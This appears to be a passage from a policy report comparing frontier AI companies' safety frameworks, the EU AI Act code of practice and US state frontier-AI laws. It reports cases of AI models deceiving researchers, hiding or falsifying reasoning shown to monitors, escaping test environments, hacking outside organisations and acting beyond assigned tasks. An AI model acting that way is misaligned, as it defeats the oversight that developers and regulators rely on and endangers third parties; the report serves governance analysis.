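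That changed on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. The right-hand column below describes version 3.4, in force since July.

| | Until February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | Its models advance faster than it can put the required safeguards in place | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead; or it has strong evidence that every rival at or near that level can contain catastrophic risk |
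| What it must achieve before going on | Its own models' risk is acceptable | If it is ahead, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; if its rivals are careful, safety at least as good as theirs |
| What it does in other cases | The same | It "would strongly consider pausing" |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. A model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon would therefore not trigger the duty to delay. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections for such models.

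Neither duty applies in a close race against rivals who are careless, or whose safety Anthropic cannot judge. Such a race is also where a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

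In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. These duties would give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did, but Anthropic can meet them and still build the model.

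### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had made this commitment, and he asks why anyone else should make it if Anthropic can't. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The company had even warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

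The employee conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees using the comparison more than a dozen times and urging the commenter to hold the company to the promise.

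The defence is mostly right as far as the written text goes. Anthropic had reserved the power to change its promise, and it announced and explained the change. But some people apparently relied on what employees told them. A promise that a company can change after giving notice also doesn't offer much protection, because the company can change it just when keeping it becomes difficult.

The new policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which was unconditional. Anthropic now says that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company could argue that signatories set their own thresholds, and that it may take rivals into account when deciding which risks are intolerable. That reading is strained, because a threshold that rises whenever a competitor behaves badly does little to constrain a developer.

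### The other companies' clauses about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework makes a firmer commitment to pause. If a model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two capability levels, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

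OpenAI's policy differs from Anthropic's when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI may relax its promise only if it has evidence that a rival is careless, so without that evidence the promise stands. Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or has evidence that its rivals are careful, and otherwise it may continue.

OpenAI's clause could still lead to a slow decline in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60 percent. OpenAI could drop to 70 percent and remain more protective than the rival, and a third company with a similar clause could then drop to 65 percent. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

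Google DeepMind's framework is the least definite of the three. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and METR lists it among the frameworks with conditions for halting development and deployment. But in version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not say what it would have to prove about a rival before deciding not to adopt them.

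### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's promise became relevant to Astra, an upcoming model, in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

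Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was responding to both the Hugging Face hack and Astra. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns.

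It is unclear whether this was the halt the framework required. Some Astra training continued under the stricter controls, which seems to fall short of a halt. But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, which a company can do quickly. To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had reached the threshold.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite only after Astra had probably reached that level. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model behind the hack had gone unmonitored because OpenAI underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

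On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, and it released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. The voluntary promise had therefore delayed a model and changed how OpenAI secured it. But outsiders knew about the pause only because OpenAI described it, and without access to the company's computing records they could not tell how much work had stopped.

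### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*).

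GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had named a model, given a reason for withholding it and released a later one instead, but not how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short, because the 2025 framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable deception either. They also cannot tell from the new version number whether OpenAI fixed the old model or trained another, or whether its standard for release stayed the same. An independent evaluator would have to run the same tests on both models to find out. That became more feasible on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company.

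The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes withhold a finished model, but weaker evidence that it would do so at great commercial cost. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold this model, because customers don't want a model that lies to them and uses their apps without permission, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. A harder test would be a model that works very well for paying customers but is dangerous when a few people misuse it.

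### Models that never leave the company

Shelving a model prevents customers from using it, but the developer can still keep the weights and use the model for its own research. Karnofsky's example pledge would have prevented this, since it forbade even storing a model the company could not secure.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future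 frontier models internal, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But neither company's reply contradicted the main claims. OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

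Anthropic is right about internal use. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but does much less about a model that works against its developer, which is the danger Apollo Research described. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack. They are also so useful that a company that has one will find it hard not to use it. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

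Both companies have rules for internal use, but neither bans it. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than those it has already analysed. Staff may use the model in the meantime. An outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information, though the trust can also request one.

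At OpenAI, a model that reaches High for hacking needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. By November the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration. Such a rule would close much of the gap, because it would apply before anyone had a finished model to release or keep.

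### Stopping alone or together

The simplest argument for a unilateral halt is that a company can always stop its own contribution to the danger. If its model might escape its control, stopping removes that risk whatever its rivals do. Because a halt would be a sacrifice for a leading company, it would also be evidence that the company's warnings are sincere, and might persuade governments to act.

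Anthropic objects that stopping alone may make the other developers more dangerous. Whether this would cancel the benefit of stopping depends partly on how dangerous the developer that stops was. As an invented example, suppose three developers each have a 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, or about 6 percent in total. If one stops, the total falls to about 4 percent, and the risk from each of the other two would have to rise from 2 to 3 percent to cancel the gain. But if the one that stops was careful and had only a 0.5 percent chance, the total falls from about 4.5 to 4 percent, and the risk from each of the others would have to rise only to 2.25 percent.

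The argument against a company stopping on its own is strongest when that company is much safer than its rivals, and most companies probably think they are. The argument also leaves out the pressure that a leading developer puts on other developers by continuing.

When OpenAI paused for two weeks, Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI soon released a new flagship, so the pause cannot have weakened its position much, though a year-long halt might have.

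Conditional promises are a middle course. A company undertakes to stop if its competitors do, so it does not have to choose between racing and surrendering the lead. Company X, the imaginary developer, might put it this way:

> If our home government's testing institute certifies that companies Y and Z have stopped training models above an agreed level of capability, we will stop within 14 days and will not resume before they do.

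This clause names the parties, the act, the trigger and the checker. However, the institute would need access to internal information at Y and Z, and one of them may be in a country that refuses to allow it. The clause also fails if Y and Z sign the same wording, since each company then waits for the other two to stop first. A shared threshold avoids that problem because it obliges each company to stop when its own model reaches it.

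OpenAI has been moving towards this idea. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading developers and for government measures to change their incentives and monitor them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a later post by OpenAI's leaders proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified where the limit should be or how a company would pass.

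## The European Union's code of practice for large models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has legally required developers of the largest AI models to assess and reduce severe risks since 2 August 2025. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can meet this requirement, and much of it resembles what they had already promised in Seoul or written into their own frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with companies' voluntary practices.

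### Which models the rules cover

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

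A developer could dispute almost every part of that definition, so the Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in company X's pledge. The developer must then notify the Commission, the EU's executive, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how serious an incident has to be before they must report it.

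The code fills in these details. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code. Even following the whole code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its text.

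### What a company must do before release

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts with a safety framework. Every signatory that has a model with systemic risk must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. Cohere signed the code and published a framework without capability thresholds, which would not be enough if it had a model with systemic risk.

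The company then decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. It explains the decision in a model report, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
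- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out

The random samples are a good idea because they let officials see for themselves what the company scored as a pass. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release, so this is a weaker check than the safety case the scientists in Venice proposed.

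A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came 22 days after release, would have missed even that deadline by a day. The public may wait longer or see less, since companies need only publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

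### Outside evaluators and security

Signatories must evaluate the model themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate it. The evaluators should get enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 working days in most cases. Where appropriate, they should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code came out. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified.

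That could become a loophole, because few organisations can do this work and the company judges who is qualified. The company must still treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office.

On security, the code is far more specific than the White House commitments, whose standard was an "appropriately secure environment". Companies should keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights, and check the backgrounds of staff who could access them. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. Their security must at least withstand insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

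Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter, wanted protection against state-level hackers. The code requires this only if a company should expect such attackers, given what its models can do. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" becomes a number of days in the code, depending on the harm.

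| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

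The deadline for the initial report runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Near misses have no separate deadline, but Samwald and colleagues expect companies to consider them when they reassess a model.

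### What the code adds to the Seoul promise

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, they will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A weakness of both promises is that the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

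But under the code a company has to defend that decision to a regulator, who can disagree. The promise also explicitly covers a company's own use of a model. If the risks later turn out to be unacceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the failure as a breach of the Act.

Measure 4.2 has no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. This is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code but whose own frameworks make some safeguards or pauses depend on what rivals do. Either could try to write its rivals' behaviour into its definition of acceptable risk, but it would then have to convince the AI Office that the model's risks were still acceptable. A company also cannot easily defend a dangerous model by comparing it with a rival's, because the comparison only counts if the company knows the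 other model in detail and has no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

### The drafts and the signatures

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code and revised it after comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The preface to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions a public survey and workshops for AI providers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that such workshops gave these providers privileged access.

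The main dispute was over which risks companies would have to assess. Earlier drafts required them to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed what legislators had agreed, while Meta complained that the requirements were unworkable. It is hard to tell how much lobbying influenced the change, since the experts were hearing from all sides. As a compromise, the final text leaves discrimination out of the four compulsory risks but requires companies to draw on it and other examples when they decide what else to assess.

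The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Those eight are half of the original Seoul signatories. Mistral promised a framework at Seoul and again by signing the code, but had not published one as of June 2026. In some cases, the code allows a company to show its framework only to the AI Office.

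xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, as Outlook Business (2025) reported. Meta refused to sign anything. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list.

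Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an overstatement, since Meta did not sign, but a company that wants to sell its models in Europe must still meet the legal duties underlying the code.

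### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Refusing to answer a request for information is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

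An amendment has postponed other parts of the Act. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, rules for high-risk uses of AI now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It asked more than 30 providers how they secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

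In September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission has not announced any fine or recall under these rules.

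The first dispute about incident reports also involves OpenAI. In May 2026, its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code gave OpenAI five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. But the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may be able to argue that it did not have to file one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

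### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can use its powers over a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centered on when a company places something on the market. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired.

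The code supports the Commission's reading, since signatories agree to assess risks and report incidents throughout a model's life. However, it cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not. The code also requires a model report only when a company puts a model on the market, so a company could use a very dangerous model internally for months without sending one. Recalling a model would not help if the company had never put it on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can shut down the model that caused an incident and say it is using another one. He suggested regulators could require specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

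### Burden, vagueness and capacity

Critics object that the rules are a heavy burden because the model report is long and a company must update it before releasing a change that materially affects the model's abilities or risks. This could mean a lot of paperwork for a developer that improves its models every few weeks. The Commission replies that following the code is less work than proving compliance in other ways. The safety chapter also applies to only a small number of developers, who already do much of what it requires, and it has simpler procedures for small firms. xAI signed this chapter but rejected the other two, which suggests that the safety duties were not the hardest to accept.

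The complaint that "systemic risk" is vague has more merit. The Act ties the term to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better one. The computing threshold and the four compulsory risks make it fairly clear which models are covered and what their developers must assess, but not how much risk is acceptable. The code also uses the word "appropriate" dozens of times. It defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, while the Bletchley Declaration leaves it undefined, and a regulator can reject a company's interpretation.

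This makes the regulator's capacity especially important. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems the best use of a small staff, though it would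 leave other developers largely unchecked.

The Commission also needs the political will to impose fines. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement, ending in early February 2027 at the latest, to influence how the Commission acts for years.

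## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, although its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as companies promised in Seoul, and to follow it.

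### Two stricter bills

California's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

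Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any computing threshold, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk and its shutdown and audit requirements. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53.

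The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended act in March 2026. The act no longer contains the ban, and it closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

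### What the three laws require

The laws cover frontier developers, who train the largest models, and impose more duties on those with high revenue, called large frontier developers. New York exempts companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

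| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same two classes of developer |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | The same | The same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report on each new model | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment | Before deployment |
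| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff, with an anonymous channel at large developers | None in the act itself | Yes, with confidential channels |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year for large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Separate limits for first and later violations |
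| Who may sue | The attorney general (employees can sue over retaliation) | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The California law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. The definition does not cover ordinary fraud or discrimination.

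SB 53 also covers models that developers use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Illinois will require similar summaries, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

### Rules that a company writes for itself

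The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists subjects that a developer's framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights and use of outside evaluators. The developer decides what to promise on each, and none of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

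Suppose company X writes that it will not release a model that more than doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task. In its trial, a model raises that rate from 5 to 12 percent. If X releases the model anyway, the attorney general has a simple case. But if X had written only that it would "consider appropriate safeguards" for any model that gave novices meaningful help, it could discuss safeguards, release the same model and probably be within the law.

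The advantage of this approach is that the state doesn't have to set thresholds, which legislators would find hard to agree on and which could be out of date within a year. A company also can't easily complain that a rule is unworkable when it wrote the rule itself. And the law gives some force to promises that companies could previously break without legal penalty, so a developer that publishes a detailed framework to impress customers or regulators now has to follow it.

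The disadvantage is that the law gives companies another reason to be vague. A company that makes many precise promises has more ways to break the law than one that makes a few loose ones. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so it can weaken a threshold before a model reaches it.

The required list of subjects sets a low minimum, because a company can address a subject without committing to much. The EU code limits vagueness more effectively by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers. A company that sells in both markets might write one framework to satisfy both sets of rules, and California would then be enforcing a framework written to the EU's more specific requirements. OpenAI did roughly this, with results described below.

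### One incident and two deadlines

A hypothetical incident shows how the reporting rules differ. In early 2027, when both the California and New York laws are in force, an agent that company X is testing escapes its test environment and disables part of a hospital's computer network. As a result, a patient is given the wrong dose of a drug and is injured. Under the California law, loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident.

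- **Monday 1 March, 9 a.m.** X confirms that its agent was responsible. It is still unclear how the agent got out.
- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.** If the agent is still running and other patients are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California requires X to have told a suitable authority, such as the police, by now.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.** New York's 72 hours run out. X must report the incident even if its engineers are still reading the logs.
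- **Tuesday 16 March.** California's 15 days run out. X must tell the Office of Emergency Services when the incident happened, why it qualifies as critical, what happened in plain language, and whether the model was in internal use.

X could send both states the same report on Thursday, so New York's deadline is likely to become the national one for companies covered by both laws. Taking the extra 12 days would let X send California a better explanation, but it would also delay a warning to other hospitals if the agent had exploited a flaw in common software. A short first report followed by a fuller one, as the EU code requires, would provide both an early warning and a better explanation.

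X might also dispute when the reporting period began. An engineer may have seen strange network traffic a week earlier without recognising its cause. Officials have little reason to question the Monday date unless somebody inside X tells them about that engineer.

More importantly, many serious incidents don't have to be reported. If the agent had disabled the same network without injuring anyone, California would not have required a report for the loss of control alone. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can be reportable without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So it is arguable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack in California. The EU code is broader on this point because it covers any serious cybersecurity breach.

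The public can't see how well the duty is working either. California keeps the individual reports confidential, which may encourage companies to be frank, and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Outsiders don't yet know how many reports the state has received, or from whom.

### Employees and auditors

Employees are usually the first to know when a company departs from its own framework. In California, staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Developers may not punish these staff for reporting, and the staff can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

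The whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI law does not cover all employees. It excludes, for example, a salesperson who learns that the company skipped a test, though the state's general whistleblower law may help. New York's act adds no whistleblower protection, so employees there must rely on general state law. Illinois will offer whistleblower protection and confidential channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

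Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Large developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act sets rules for the auditors' access to the company and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws that rely on developers' own documents and reports. An audit should make it harder for a developer to quietly ignore its framework, but if the framework is weak, the auditor may have to conclude that the developer complied.

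### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California requires. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assigning the model a tier from one to three for each. In September, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times.

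*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, rating Astra Critical for hacking. According to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment for loss of control. The law only requires a company to follow the rules it sets for itself. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder.

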